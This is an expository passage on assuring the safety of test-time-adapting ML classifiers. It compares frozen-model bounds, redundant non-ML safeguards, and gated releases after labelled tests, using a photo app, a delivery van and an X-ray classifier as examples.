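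A check without a guarantee can still improve average results. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) describes a method that adjusts stored class statistics to each batch without changing the network's weights. Over 307 test cases, applying the adjustment every time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.35 points compared with the frozen model, while applying it only when the batch passed a check raised accuracy by 1.69 points. An average gain doesn't limit the harm in any one deployment, though.

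The cap on disagreement described earlier requires no assumption about labels. But a 10% cap is little use in a safety case if the frozen model misses 30% of cyclists in fog. The frozen model would already be unacceptable, and the adapted model could be worse.

### Relying on the surrounding system

According to the original AMLAS guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), redundancy from components that don't use machine learning may reduce what engineers have to show about the learned component. Its example of a safety requirement is that a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. If a LiDAR monitor and the brakes can prevent every collision there, engineers can assign the requirement to them instead of the learned component.

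Of the four arguments, only this one permits unlimited weight changes in service without evidence about the adapted weights. However, it has to be made separately for each hazard. If the van's software uses the class to predict how fast a figure will move, the classifier must still meet the requirement for that prediction. The fallback must also work in the fog that prompted the adaptation.

Hawkins and colleagues also let engineers take human oversight into account, but they warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A clinician who has seen an adapted model give good answers for months may be slow to notice when it goes wrong.

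### Releasing updates after a labelled test

In a gated release, the model adapts in shadow, and a saved version enters service only if it passes a test on labelled data. The evidence then again applies to the weights in use, which satisfies the argument for freezing. People also have time to do the impact assessment that transfer assurance requires. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews similar arrangements for ordinary updates, in which monitoring during operation triggers a new safety evaluation.

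AMLAS requires developers to keep verification data separate from development data. For example, an operator could hold back every tenth image from adaptation and have annotators label some of them. Repeated testing also needs a stricter pass mark. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Lowering the chance for each update to 0.25% reduces the overall chance to about 5%.

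A fleet also needs version control. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires operators to ensure that every deployment uses only the correct configurations. If each of 1,000 vans adapts its own copy of the model, the developer has 1,000 models to test. Testing one shared version takes less work, but a version adapted mostly to images from dusty lenses may perform worse on images from clean ones.

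### A photo library and a delivery van

Suppose a phone app uses an adapting classifier to sort photographs into albums. The next table compares this classifier with the van's, which identifies pedestrians and cyclists.

| Argument | Photo library | Delivery van |
|---|---|---|
| Every reachable model verified | Feasible for the last layer, but hardly worth the effort | Last layer only, in conditions where the frozen model is also good enough |
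| Limited harm relative to the frozen model | Survives with a cap on disagreement | Fails in fog that makes the frozen model unsafe |
| Safe surrounding system | Survives if the app never deletes or shares a photograph because of its label | Survives for obstacles that LiDAR can detect in time |
| Labelled test before release | Survives, with users' corrections as labels | Survives for slow changes such as dust on the lens |

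A user loses a few seconds when the app picks the wrong album, so the developer could accept the 10.5% bound from 27 independent streams and add a button that restores the source weights. The developer would need stronger evidence if the app deleted photos it classified as duplicates.

For the van, the developer could combine two of the arguments. LiDAR and brakes would prevent collisions with obstacles, and the developer could update the classifier every few weeks as the lens ages, after testing each new version on labelled data. In fog, the van would keep the last tested version and slow down. The classifier could adapt continuously only for tasks in which a wrong class can't cause harm, such as counting vans for a traffic survey.

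For a classifier that finds disease in X-rays, the surrounding system offers less protection unless a clinician reads every image independently. A labelled test is more practical there than in the van, because updates are far less frequent and a new scanner stays in use for years. The clinic can keep using the old version, with a clinician checking its results, until experts have labelled enough images from the new scanner.
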